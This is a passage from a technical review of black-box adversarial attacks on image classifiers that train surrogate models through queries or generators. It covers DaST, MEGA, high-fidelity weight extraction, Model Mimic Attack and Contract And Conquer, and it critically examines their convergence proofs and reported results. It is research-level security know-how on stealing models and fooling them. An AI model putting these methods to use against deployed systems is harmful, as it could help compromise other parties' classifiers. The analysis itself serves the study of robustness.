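Here S_ρ is the set in round ρ, V(x) is the victim's label for x, and F_{V(x)} is the surrogate's output for that label. The step size λ was 0.1, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The set doubles each round, so 150 seeds become 9,600 pictures after six rounds.

Each new picture lies a short step from an old one, in a direction that should make the surrogate more confident of the victim's label. If the victim gives the new picture a different label, the surrogate was wrong about that direction, and retraining corrects the error. Natural pictures alone may never reveal such errors because they don't vary in every direction, as the two-coordinate example showed.

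The queries also have to stay fairly close to natural images. When Papernot and colleagues tried Gaussian noise, the surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise does not represent the inputs the victim was trained on. A digit classifier has to give noise some label, but that label reveals little about where the classifier separates a 3 from an 8.

The researchers tested nine surrogate architectures against a digit classifier they had trained themselves:

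| Surrogate architecture | Accuracy (%) | Transfer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the victim | 82.81 | 75.74 |
| Five other convolutional networks | 74.67–79.19 | 61.17–65.95 |
| Three networks without convolutional layers | 68.99–71.25 | 43.48–54.45 |

These attacks had a very large perturbation budget, 0.4 of the full pixel range, more than six times the 16/255 common for colour photographs. With a budget of 0.25, only 22.35% of examples transferred from the surrogate that shared the victim's architecture.

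Papernot and colleagues concluded that accuracy and transfer are not strongly correlated, based on a traffic-sign experiment in which a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as two with 71.42%. In the digit experiment, however, the correlation across all nine surrogates is 0.88, though architecture accounts for most of it. Among the five other convolutional networks, the correlation is −0.26, which means little with so few points.

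Two further results suggest that gradients matter more than accuracy. Tripling the step size changed accuracy by at most 3%, but cut transfer at a budget of 0.25 from 22.35% to 10.82%. A pixel-by-pixel comparison of the signs of the two models' loss gradients showed that agreement grew over the rounds, mainly in the centre of the image, where the digit is. Surrogates that transferred poorly had fewer pixels where the signs often agreed.

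In an attack on a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind, 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on a surrogate with 81.20% accuracy also fooled the classifier. Another surrogate, whose training set was expanded from hand-drawn digits, had only 67.00% accuracy, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples still transferred.

Doubling the set each round turns 100 seeds into 102,400 queries after ten rounds. Extending only a random sample of 400 pictures per round, from the fourth round on, reduces this to 3,600. With this sampling and a step that periodically changes sign, the surrogate matched 82.90% of the victim's labels, compared with 78.01% for the original procedure.

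### Letting a generator invent the queries

Even a small seed set requires some suitable pictures. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, removed that requirement with a generator, a network that turns random noise z into a picture. The surrogate learns to match the victim's answers on these pictures, while the generator learns to make pictures on which the two models disagree. Let d be the distance between the models' outputs, which is a cross-entropy for hard labels and the size of the difference between the two lists of probabilities for soft labels. The losses of surrogate and generator are then

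$$L_S=d\big(V(x),S(x)\big),\qquad L_G=e^{-d(V(x),S(x))}+\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(S(x),n\big),\qquad x=G(z,n)$$

The first term of L_G shrinks as disagreement between the surrogate and the victim grows. The second term pushes the generator to produce pictures of a requested class n, because without it the generator may cover only a few classes. DaST's generator has a separate branch for each class for the same reason. Ideally, the victim would classify the pictures for the second term, but training on its output would require its gradient, so the surrogate classifies them instead.

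The disagreement term also lacks the victim's gradient. As Hong, Huang and Chen (2022) point out in *MEGA*, DaST treats the victim's output as a constant. The generator therefore learns how changing the image would affect the surrogate's output, but not how it would affect the victim's. If both outputs change in the same way, the disagreement does not grow as intended.

On MNIST with soft labels, DaST's surrogate was 97.82% accurate, and examples computed on it with I-FGSM (which these papers call BIM) fooled the victim 96.36% of the time. Examples from a surrogate trained on the victim's own training set fooled it 85.70% of the time. With hard labels, DaST's attack success rate fell to 64.61%.

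In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the victim was a VGG-16 and the surrogate a ResNet-50. With soft labels, the surrogate was only 25.15% accurate, yet its attack success rate was 59.71%, about the same as the 59.18% of a surrogate trained on the real pictures. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a VGG-13, whose architecture is closer to the victim's, raised success with I-FGSM to 93.13% but lowered success with single-step FGSM from 39.63% to 6.87%. Ranking surrogates by a single attack method is therefore unreliable.

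Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient Data Free Black-box Adversarial Attack*, examined what goes wrong during this kind of training. In their run of DaST, both losses oscillated sharply, accuracy stayed around 10%, and the attack success rate gradually fell. In their run of DFME, which trains through a similar game but uses extra queries to estimate the victim's gradient, the surrogate's loss was steadier and stayed near zero, but accuracy remained low. The generator had collapsed into producing similar pictures that the surrogate already labelled correctly, so the surrogate could learn nothing more from them.

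Oscillation also makes it hard to know when to stop training. Hong and colleagues note that DaST saves the surrogate at every iteration and keeps the most accurate one. Identifying the most accurate one requires real labelled pictures, which an attacker without data does not have.

### Changing the generator's aim

Zhang and colleagues start each epoch with a fresh generator. They train it to make pictures that the surrogate assigns to randomly chosen labels, rather than pictures on which the surrogate and victim disagree. An extra loss term favours an even spread of classes. The victim then labels the pictures, and the surrogate trains on them.

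The surrogate's loss gives extra weight to images on which the surrogate and victim disagree, since their boundaries must differ nearby. It also gives extra weight to images for which an adversarial example computed on the surrogate already gets the same label from both models, which suggests that their boundaries are close there. Checking the victim's label for these examples requires additional queries. Removing any one of the three additions (the even spread or either weighting) lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.26% to between 93.78% and 97.34%. DFME reached about 43% with the same number of queries, so most of the improvement probably comes from the generator's new objective.

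MEGA also replaces the competition with cooperation. Its generator makes pictures about which the surrogate is confident, whatever their class:

$$L_G=-\log\max_k S_k\big(G(z)\big)$$

The reasoning is that a well-trained victim is usually confident about real pictures, so its confidence can serve as a rough substitute for realism. MEGA also uses the same noise inputs throughout and trains the surrogate thoroughly on each set of pictures before updating the generator. Hong and colleagues prove that the surrogate's loss converges if, after each round, the surrogate matches all the victim's labels on the generated pictures and both models become more confident about the new ones. The proof covers only generated pictures, and the hard-label surrogate was just 52.04% accurate on real pictures from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing.

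A third group took nearly the opposite view of confidence. Sun, Cheng and colleagues, in *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack*, also from 2022, argue that pictures deep inside a class do not teach the surrogate how the victim makes decisions. Their generator minimises the gap between the surrogate's raw score s for the requested class k and its highest score for any other class:

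$$L_{\mathrm{sim}}=\Big|\max_{i\neq k}s_i(x)-s_k(x)\Big|$$

The gap is zero exactly on the surrogate's decision boundary. Another term spreads each class's images along its borders with all the other classes.

Pictures near a boundary may not look like anything recognisable, so Sun and colleagues added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones and so pushes the generator towards realism. It trains on 4,000 pictures from an unrelated collection, such as photographs of birds or places, so the method is not strictly data-free. On CIFAR-10 with hard labels, attack success rose from 10.16% with only the term for the requested class to 24.73% with the discriminator added, and to 75.00% with the boundary and spreading terms as well.

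The table gives untargeted success rates for FGSM in the first row, PGD for Sun and colleagues, and I-FGSM elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues trained until convergence, and Sun and colleagues trained for a fixed number of epochs, so their rows have no query budget.

| Method | Dataset and victim | Training queries | Soft labels (%) | Hard labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional network | about 9,600 | – | 43.48–75.74 |
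| Zhou and colleagues (DaST) | MNIST, convolutional network | – | 96.36 | 64.61 |
| Zhou and colleagues (DaST) | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | – | 59.71 | 28.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues | MNIST, convolutional network | 20,000 | 97.46 | 95.90 |
| Zhang and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 250,000 | 99.32 | 99.22 |
| Hong and colleagues (MEGA) | MNIST, convolutional network | 350,000 soft, 340,000 hard | 61.76 | 65.26 |
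| Hong and colleagues (MEGA) | CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 170,000 soft, 200,000 hard | 60.18 | 60.02 |
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | – | 77.54 | 75.00 |
| Sun and colleagues | Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-50 | – | 62.81 | 60.98 |

Comparisons of success rates between papers are unreliable because victims, perturbation budgets and implementations differ. For example, DaST's soft-label success rate on MNIST with I-FGSM was 96.36% in the original paper, 58.55% in Zhang and colleagues' tests after 10 million queries, and 27.93% in Hong and colleagues' tests. The newer methods' gains over DaST within each paper are better evidence, though each team ran the DaST baseline itself.

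All these generators must be retrained for every new victim. *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks* (2023) avoids this by taking the images from a pretrained diffusion model.

### Does a closer copy transfer better?

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, treats a copy's accuracy, its fidelity and how well adversarial examples transfer from it to the victim as separate measures. Few papers measure all three carefully. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a later review, found so many papers reporting only transfer that it left them out of its analysis.

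For a perfect copy, transfer must be perfect too. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, came close to this by computing the victim's weights instead of training a surrogate. Their attack works on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero until its input becomes positive. Such a network is linear in pieces, with a kink wherever a unit switches on or off. The attack has four steps:

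1. Move along a straight line through the space of inputs and locate the kinks.
2. At each kink, compare the slopes on either side. The difference reveals one unit's weights, apart from their scale and a common sign.
3. Use a few more queries to determine the sign. The scale does not matter, because the next layer can compensate for it.
4. Solve for the output layer by least squares.

The researchers used some ordinary training to correct small numerical errors that remained in the larger networks. The resulting copies had 50,000 to 400,000 parameters and matched 99.31% to 100% of the victim's labels on MNIST. Adversarial examples computed on the copies with 20 steps of PGD transferred to the victim 100% of the time, with perturbation budgets of 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 for CIFAR-10.

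These copies had nearly the same weights as the victim, and therefore nearly the same gradients, so the result doesn't show that 99% fidelity is enough for surrogates in general. The attacker also had generous conditions, seeing raw scores as 64-bit numbers and making between about 600,000 and 4.8 million queries. To copy a deeper network, the attacker would have to work out which layer each kink belongs to, and errors would grow from layer to layer.

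When a surrogate learns from labels, its fidelity on clean pictures can greatly overstate how well it agrees with the victim on the inputs that matter to an attack. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained copies of a Fashion-MNIST classifier, varying only the random choices made in training. The copies agreed with the victim on 93.4% of test pictures but only 67.1% of adversarial examples computed on the victim. Even when a copy had the same starting weights as the victim and saw the data in the same order, the figures were only 93.7% and 73.6%.

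High fidelity on clean images may not be evidence of copying, because two models that are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of inputs, whether or not one learned from the other. In one of Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the victim was trained on a billion Instagram images and the surrogate, a ResNet-50, on ImageNet. Fidelity, measured on each model's top five classes, was 94.64% when the surrogate learned from the victim's answers to 1.3 million queries, and 93.93% when it learned from ImageNet's own labels, without any queries.

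A real copy must reproduce even the victim's mistakes, which are the hardest part to learn. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) found that a copy's fidelity rises with the victim's accuracy but does not exceed it. Of two victims with the same architecture, the more accurate one was easier to copy.

For imperfect copies, the best available comparisons are between pairs of surrogates used against the same kind of victim in the same paper. The table below uses accuracy as a stand-in for fidelity, which is reasonable when the victim is accurate. All the surrogates were trained without real data, and every attack used I-FGSM.

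| Dataset | Less accurate surrogate | More accurate surrogate | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in success (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DaST: 68.69% accurate, 27.83% success | MEGA: 89.43% accurate, 65.26% success | 20.7 | 37.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | DaST: 33.07% accurate, 85.10% success | MEGA: 52.04% accurate, 87.10% success | 19.0 | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | DFME: 43.9% accurate, 97.8% success | Zhang and colleagues: 61.9% accurate, 98.0% success | 18.0 | 0.2 |

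Similar gains in accuracy led to very different gains in attack success. On CIFAR-10, attacks from both surrogates succeeded close to 100% of the time, so the better surrogate could hardly improve on the other. The Fashion-MNIST victim was also easy to fool, even with a surrogate that got two pictures in three wrong. Higher accuracy helped most on MNIST, where attack success was otherwise low.

Within a single training run, a surrogate's accuracy and its attack success rate usually rise together. Zhang and colleagues call the two highly correlated on the basis of such training curves. But almost everything about a surrogate improves early in training, including its gradients, so the curves can't show which improvement makes the attacks transfer.

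A mismatch in architecture can also weaken transfer, even when fidelity is high. *Army of Thieves* (2023) copied a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 into several other architectures. The copies had high accuracy and agreed well with the victim, but transfer was 54.81% from an EfficientNet, 52.41% from a MobileNet and 59.66% from an AlexNet, lower than when the copy shared the victim's architecture. *Army of Thieves* attributes the difference to decision boundaries that the copies did not capture.

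*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found that, for a fixed victim and budget, attack success correlated much more strongly with the surrogate's smoothness and the similarity of its gradients to the victim's than with its accuracy. The study did not distil the victim, but its result fits the evidence from distilled copies. Better fidelity seems to help mainly when it also brings the surrogate's gradients closer to the victim's.

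A direct test of how fidelity affects transfer would train many copies with one architecture, vary only their fidelity, and plot transfer against fidelity for a victim that is neither trivial nor impossible to fool. Published comparisons usually also change the training method or the architecture. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) examines whether high-fidelity copies behave like their victims, but it tests fairness, not adversarial examples.

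### What the copy costs

With ten classes, a hard label provides at most 3.3 bits of information. Once the surrogate's top class matches the victim's, the surrogate can learn little more from that image's hard label, but probabilities (soft labels) can keep correcting it. *Fully Exploiting Every Real Sample* (2024) compared the two kinds of label on a dataset of 200 bird species, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Attacks using five earlier stealing methods succeeded 21% to 29% of the time with hard labels and 34% to 40% with soft labels.

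However, how much attack success drops with hard labels depends on the queries. DaST's success on CIFAR-10 roughly halved, while the methods of Zhang and colleagues and Sun and colleagues lost less than four points in each row of the table of methods. Both methods concentrate on the region between classes, where hard labels are most informative. One weights disagreements, and the other generates images near the surrogate's boundary.

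A victim with more classes is harder to copy. DaST's generator grows with every class because each has its own branch. Zhang and colleagues used one generator for all classes but needed larger batches to keep the images varied. When they moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100 with the same 250,000 queries, each class got a tenth as many. Their untargeted success with hard labels fell from 99.22% to 91.31%, and their targeted success from 76.95% to 46.88%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, Sun and colleagues reached 28.62% targeted success with hard labels. None of these data-free methods was tested on ImageNet's full 1,000 classes.

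Suitable pictures can replace many queries. Jagielski and colleagues gave an attacker the CIFAR-10 training pictures without their labels and used semi-supervised learning, which also trains on pictures the victim has not labelled. The copy reached 88.79% fidelity with 250 queries, while ordinary training reached 87.37% with 4,000 queries. Real pictures also improve transfer. When Hong and colleagues queried their MNIST victim with real digits, hard-label attack success was 80.24%, compared with 65.26% for digits generated by MEGA.

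Unsuitable pictures are much less useful on their own. Knockoff, an older method, queries the victim with ready-made pictures. When Sun and colleagues gave it the same 4,000 photographs of places that their discriminator used, its hard-label success rate against the CIFAR-10 VGG-16 was 16.86%, compared with 75.00% for their own method. Varying the collection between 1,000 and 5,000 pictures made little difference in their tests, so it probably served mainly as a guide to what natural pictures look like.

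An attacker could also attack the victim directly, repeatedly adjusting one picture according to the victim's answers. The number of queries then grows with the number of pictures, whereas a surrogate takes a fixed number of queries to train and none afterwards. Against a digit classifier hosted by Microsoft, Zhou and colleagues reached 98.35% success with 20 million training queries, while a direct hard-label attack reached 100% with an average of 671 queries per picture.

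At those rates, the surrogate saves queries overall only after about 30,000 pictures. If a direct attack needed the same number of queries per picture against Zhang and colleagues' MNIST victim, their surrogate would make up for its query budget of 20,000 after about 30 pictures. For CIFAR-10, where they used 250,000 queries, this would take about 370 pictures, though a direct attack on colour pictures may need a different number of queries.

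Another advantage of the direct attack is that it can continue until the victim makes a mistake. An example from a surrogate may fail, and the attacker learns this only by trying it on the victim. But a direct attack sends the victim many near-identical pictures, which Zhou and colleagues argue are easier to trace than DaST's varied ones. Copying the whole victim is wasteful for an attacker who wants to change the label of just one picture. Distilling only the victim's behaviour around that picture may be enough.

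## Distillation attacks with a guarantee of success

Model Mimic Attack and its successor, Contract And Conquer, each include a proof that the attack must eventually succeed. Both proofs are short and depend on assumptions about the surrogate that are easy to overlook.

### Learning from failed attempts

The two methods share a loop. Call the picture under attack x.

1. Query the victim on x and on a starting set of other pictures, and train a surrogate on the answers.
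2. Compute an adversarial example on the surrogate, within the perturbation budget around x.
3. Send it to the victim. If the victim gives it the same wrong class as the surrogate did, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the example and the victim's answer to the training set, train the surrogate again and return to step 2.

As in Papernot and colleagues' method, the added examples correct the surrogate where it mispredicted the victim's output. But this surrogate only has to match the victim near x, not on every image as theirs did, so it can be small and start from very little data.

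*Knowledge Distillation in Local-Region for Black-Box Adversarial Examples* (Lukianov, Perminov and colleagues, 2025) tested Model Mimic Attack on ResNet-50 victims with a perturbation budget of 0.05, for pixel values from 0 to 1. The surrogate was a network with three convolutional layers. It started from ten images from the test set of the victim's dataset, and each round produced up to ten adversarial examples.

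| Dataset | Labels | Average queries | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Soft | 32.8 | 99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Hard | 69.2 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Soft | 24 | 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard | 48.1 | 95.4 |

These query counts are very low. With hard labels on CIFAR-10, RayS, the most successful rival attack, fooled the victim model 98% of the time but needed 574 queries on average.

Larger surrogates did much worse. Against the same CIFAR-10 victim with soft labels, a ResNet-18 surrogate needed 530 queries and a ResNet-34 needed 4,160. The ResNet-18's starting set alone had 600 images, so the query counts apparently exclude the starting set. This matters little for the small network, which started with ten images. With only five starting images and five examples per round, the small network never produced a working adversarial example.

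Another experiment tested whether repeated distillation helps, with a fixed total of 200 queries divided between training examples and attacks. On CIFAR-10, 66% of the attacks succeeded after one round of distillation, 68% after ten and 72% after nineteen. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 84%, 85% and 90%. Most of the success was therefore achieved after one round, when the surrogate had barely begun to learn from failed attacks, whereas the proof relies on what happens in much later rounds.

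### The proof for Model Mimic Attack

The proof covers soft labels and works by contradiction. Suppose that the attack fails in every round, and call the failed examples z₁, z₂ and so on. They all lie within the budget around x, which is a closed and bounded region, so the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem implies that some subsequence of them converges. Therefore, for any distance d > 0, there are two failures, z_i and a later z_j, that are less than d apart.

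The surrogate of round j, written S_j, trained on z_i, so its output there matches the victim's to within some tolerance κ. Suppose also that no output of either model changes by more than L times the distance moved. The two models must then nearly agree at z_j as well:

$$\lVert S_j(z_j)-V(z_j)\rVert_\infty \le \kappa + 2Ld$$

One Ld allows for the change in the surrogate's output between the two points, and the other for the change in the victim's. At z_j the surrogate ranks a wrong class highest by some margin. If κ + 2Ld is less than half that margin, the victim must also rank that class highest. The example would then have transferred, which contradicts the assumption that it failed.

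The attacker can't fix the tolerance κ in advance. It must be less than half the surrogate's margin at z_j, which is known only after the surrogate has been trained to tolerance κ and the attack has found z_j. That margin may be close to zero if the attack stops as soon as the surrogate's label flips.

A small example shows that this is a real gap. Suppose there are two classes, the victim gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 everywhere in the region, and the tolerance is 0.02. Each surrogate gives the correct class slightly more than 0.5 at every training example, which satisfies the tolerance and gets every label right. At one new point its output dips slightly below 0.5. The attack finds that point, the victim classifies it correctly, and the next surrogate's output dips below 0.5 somewhere else. If the dips get shallower as the training examples get closer together, this can go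 on forever without any surrogate having a steep gradient.

The fix is to assume that the surrogate's margin at its adversarial examples always exceeds some fixed positive number. An attacker could try to ensure this by pushing each example well past the surrogate's boundary, but the perturbation budget may be too small.

Even with that repair, "eventually" could be a very long time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each can rise by the full budget, fall by it or stay the same, there are 3^3072 possible images, more than 10^1465, and any two of them differ by at least the full budget in some pixel value. Two failures must eventually come close together, but the argument doesn't guarantee that this will happen soon.

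The theorem also does not carry over to hard labels. A hard label can change between two arbitrarily close points, so the victim's label at z_i does not limit its label at z_j. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest estimating a probability of transfer in that case.

### Shrinking the search region

Contract And Conquer forces the failures together. After a failure z_j, the next search must stay within the original budget ε around x and also within a certain distance of z_j. That distance is t times the length of the last jump, where t is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Each jump is therefore at most t times as long as the one before. Starting from z₀ = x, this gives

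$$\lVert z_j-z_{j-1}\rVert_\infty \le t^{\,j-1}\varepsilon$$

The proof by Chistyakova and Pautov adds two conditions on the surrogates. First, each surrogate must fit its whole training set with a margin m, which means that for every training example it gives the victim's class a probability more than 2m above that of any other class. Second, a single gradient bound G must hold for all the surrogates, so that changing every pixel value by up to d changes no class probability by more than Gd. The proof also assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round.

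Eventually, a jump from z_{j−1} to z_j is shorter than m/G. Each of the surrogate's probabilities then changes by less than m between the two points, which is too little to erase a lead of more than 2m, so the surrogate gives both points the same class. This is the class that the victim gave z_{j−1}, because the surrogate trained on z_{j−1}. But z_j is an adversarial example for the surrogate, so the class is wrong and the victim misclassified z_{j−1}.

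The conclusion applies to the previous example, z_{j−1}, rather than the new one, z_j. The proof does not use the victim's output at z_j, so it requires no assumption about the victim's smoothness and works with hard labels. The method had counted z_{j−1} as a failure only because the surrogate and victim assigned it different wrong classes, so an attacker who accepts any wrong label would already have stopped there.

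The argument also uses surprisingly little distillation. The surrogate has to match the victim only at the latest failure. In the experiments, the starting set was x and the 299 pictures nearest to it among 10,000 held-out ones. Those 299 pictures may well help the attack in practice, but the proof doesn't use them.

### Working the bound

The jumps are certain to be short enough once t^{j−1}ε is at most m/G. The number of rounds required is then

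$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\varepsilon G/m)}{\ln(1/t)}$$

Chistyakova and Pautov set t to 0.99 and the starting radius ε to 0.125. They report neither m nor G, so the values here are illustrative. Here m = 0.1, which requires the victim's class to lead by more than 20 percentage points at every training example. The last column uses a radius of 0.25, for reasons given with the experimental results.

| Gradient bound G | Rounds, radius 0.125 | Rounds, radius 0.25 |
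|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 92 |
| 32 | 368 | 437 |
| 100 | 481 | 550 |

A gradient bound of 1 is close to the lowest possible value at the smaller radius. The surrogate's lead at x is more than 2m, and an attack can remove it only if εG exceeds m, which requires G to be above 0.8. Ordinary networks are much steeper. If a change of 4/255 takes the probability of the correct class from nearly 1 to below 0.5, G is at least about 32.

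The attacker in the ImageNet experiments had 500 queries and used 300 on the starting set. At one query per round, the remaining 200 would allow 200 rounds, enough for gradient bounds up to about 6 at the smaller radius. In practice, however, the method computes ten adversarial examples per round. If it sends all ten to the victim, 200 queries last only 20 rounds, fewer than the 23 needed even in the most favourable row. So unless the surrogates were unusually smooth, the queries ran out before the guarantee took effect.

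Shrinking the region faster improves the bound but makes it less plausible that every surrogate can be attacked. With t = 0.5 instead of 0.99, for example, the bound falls from 481 rounds to 7.

### When the surrogate cannot be attacked

If a victim gives the correct class everywhere within the starting radius, no method can find an adversarial example there, because none exists. The conditions on margin and gradients allow such a victim. For this victim, the assumption that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round must therefore fail.

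The proof also shows when the attack fails. Every example the attacker adds to the training set has the correct label, so the surrogate classifies the latest failed example correctly, with a lead of more than 2m. Once the region around that example is smaller than m/G, the surrogate's label cannot change anywhere inside it, so the next attack cannot find a point that the surrogate mislabels. For an attacker who stops at the first wrong label, the theorem therefore guarantees only that by round n, either the victim has made a mistake or the surrogate has become impossible to attack.

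The same thing can happen when the victim does have adversarial examples, because the region shrinks around failed attempts and may exclude the successful ones. Suppose an input is a single number, x is 0 and the budget is 1. The victim makes mistakes only below −0.9. The first surrogate leads the attacker to 0.8, where the victim is correct. With t = 0.5, the following jumps are at most 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. Their total is less than 0.8, so the search never gets below zero. With t = 0.99, the jumps could add up to about 79, so the search could still reach inputs below −0.9. Moving t closer to 1 makes the premise more plausible but the bound larger.

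Chistyakova and Pautov remark that an appropriate choice of architecture and training can satisfy the conditions on fitting and on attacking the surrogate at the same time, and that both are "practically verifiable". A tester can check in each round whether the surrogate fits its data and whether the attack on it succeeded, but these checks can't establish beforehand that the premise will hold until round n. For the victim with no adversarial examples, no choice of architecture could make it hold. The paper's conclusion is more cautious and lists reducing the influence of this assumption as future work.

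The gradient bound G raises a similar difficulty. Each surrogate built from standard layers has bounded gradients, but G has to cover all the surrogates, including those not yet trained. If the victim gives different labels to two training examples a distance d apart, a surrogate that fits both with margin m needs G above 2m/d. Failures that lie close together on opposite sides of the victim's boundary therefore require a larger G as the attack proceeds. A tester could build surrogates with a hard limit on their gradients, but they might then fail to fit the data.

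This limits what the guarantee adds to a robustness test, such as one for compliance with the EU AI Act. An adversarial example that the victim has misclassified already proves that the victim is not robust, however the tester found it. The theorem also doesn't establish when the tester can stop looking and conclude that no example exists, because a surrogate that can no longer be attacked in a small region around the last failure reveals very little about the rest of the original region.

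### The revised theorem

In slides from May 2026, Chistyakova and Pautov give a different version of the theorem, which assumes outright that adversarial examples exist in the contracted regions for both the surrogate and the victim. They list this assumption among the method's limitations, along with the need for bounded gradients and successful distillation.

The new version bounds the gradient of the difference between the two models' outputs. Call this bound H. At some sufficiently late failure z_k, the two outputs must differ by at most E/2, where E is a fixed number, and at each new adversarial example the surrogate's wrong class must lead by at least 2E. The jumps after z_k add up to at most εt^k/(1 − t), so the difference between the models can grow by at most H times that amount. Once this growth is below E/2, the models differ by at most E at the new example, too little to reverse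 the lead. The number of rounds is at most

$$\left\lceil \frac{\ln\!\big(2H\varepsilon/(E(1-t))\big)}{\ln(1/t)} \right\rceil + 1$$

This argument resembles the one for Model Mimic Attack but uses a geometric series instead of a convergent subsequence. It also includes the assumption missing there, because the lead of 2E is fixed in advance. The conclusion applies to the new example itself, which the victim must misclassify in the same way as the surrogate.

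The bound is larger, though, at 620 rounds for a radius of 0.25, t = 0.99, E = 0.1 and H = 1, and 1,078 rounds for H = 100 with the other values unchanged. The attacker also can't measure H, because it depends on the victim's gradient. With hard labels, the attacker can't check the condition at z_k either.

The slides describe Contract And Conquer as the first transfer-based black-box attack with a provable guarantee of convergence. The qualifier "transfer-based" is necessary because *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (2023) had already presented a black-box attack with a proven lower bound on its success probability. That attack queries the victim with randomly perturbed inputs and uses the outputs to construct a distribution of adversarial examples. The mathematics comes from randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a model's predictions over random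 noise. The bound applies to examples drawn from the distribution and is based on the victim's outputs instead of a surrogate.

### Success rates, queries and distances

Chistyakova and Pautov attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B, on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In each setting they chose 100 test pictures that the victim classified correctly. The surrogate was a ResNet-18, trained for up to 100 epochs and attacked with three steps of MI-FGSM. Contract And Conquer succeeded on all 100 pictures in all eight settings.

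The table compares it with GeoDA, which uses hard labels, and with Square Attack, which uses soft labels. Distance is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the pictures.

| Dataset and victim | Labels | Queries | Distance | Rival's success (%) | Rival's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Hard | 487.95 | 0.153 | GeoDA: 100 | 0.180 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | Hard | 488.91 | 0.165 | GeoDA: 100 | 0.190 |
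| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Hard | 291.00 | 0.061 | GeoDA: 96 | 0.071 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Hard | 489.89 | 0.070 | GeoDA: 94 | 0.071 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Soft | 489.93 | 0.122 | Square Attack: 98 | 0.250 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | Soft | 488.60 | 0.144 | Square Attack: 26 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Soft | 291.00 | 0.056 | Square Attack: 82 | 0.250 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | Soft | 489.50 | 0.050 | Square Attack: 85 | 0.250 |

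The slides attribute the 100% success rate to the theory, which seems unlikely given how many rounds the bounds require. HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and GeoDA, which have no such guarantee, also reached 100% with hard labels on the ImageNet ResNet-50. These methods typically start from an image the victim already misclassifies and move it towards x, so they almost always end with some adversarial example. A more useful measure is the final distance from x, which averaged between 0.361 and 0.551 for HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT.

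With hard labels, Contract And Conquer's advantage is in distance, and its closest competitor is GeoDA. Its lead over GeoDA is modest on ImageNet and disappears for the CIFAR-10 ViT-B, where the averages are 0.070 and 0.071. Against the transformers, two specialised attacks, PAR and AdvViT, made smaller changes when measured by overall length. On ImageNet they averaged 38.8 and 34.5, compared with 49.3 for Contract And Conquer, and PAR succeeded on every picture with only 322 queries. But both changed some pixels far more, with largest changes averaging 0.889 and 0.584.

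With soft labels, the success rates are more informative than the distances. Square Attack (Andriushchenko et al., 2020), a random search that changes square patches of the picture, had a distance of exactly 0.250 on every picture, which suggests that it always used the full change allowed. Contract And Conquer's clearest advantage in the results is on the ImageNet ViT-B, where it always succeeded, at an average distance of 0.144, while Square Attack succeeded only 26% of the time with 500 queries.

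After a success, the method reduces the starting radius and begins again, until it has nearly used up its queries. The average query counts are therefore close to the limit, which was 500 in most settings and 300 for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, and don't show how quickly the method first succeeds. With a limit of 300, a starting set of 300 pictures would have left no queries for the attack, so the set was presumably smaller for the ResNet-50, or the count omits part of it.

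The reported distances are also inconsistent with a starting radius of 0.125. In the ImageNet experiment with hard labels, the average distance was 0.153, but a method that never leaves a radius of 0.125 can't average more than 0.125. Restarting with a smaller radius could only lower the average. The slides report the same results with a starting radius of 0.250, which removes the contradiction. Square Attack's distances also fit the larger radius, although the paper lists its budget as 32/255, or about 0.125. The experiments probably used the larger radius, which is why the table of rounds includes it. Doubling the radius adds about 69 rounds to the original bound.

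No experiment isolates the effect of shrinking the region. The slides attribute the small distances to the shrinking, but the restarts with a smaller radius could produce them alone. The comparison omits Model Mimic Attack, which has the same loop without the shrinking. Even with the extra training, the method took 17.3 seconds per picture for the ImageNet ResNet-50, within the range of 4.6 to 20.1 seconds for the other hard-label attacks.

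These changes are large by the usual standards. A distance of 0.153 is about 39/255, nearly two and a half times the common budget of 16/255. The CIFAR-10 average of 0.061 is about twice the 0.03 that Jagielski and colleagues allowed. Chistyakova and Pautov don't report how often the method succeeds within a conventional budget, but their figures for the ResNet-50 with hard labels give an upper bound. The distances for its 100 ImageNet examples have an average of 0.153 and a standard deviation of 0.080, so fewer than half can have been within 16/255, whatever the distribution.

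## Distilling surrogates from other models when the victim cannot be queried

An attacker who can't query the victim can still distil another model trained for the same task, such as a publicly available ImageNet classifier. This gives the surrogate no information specific to the victim, so any gain in transfer must come from making the surrogate more representative of image classifiers in general.

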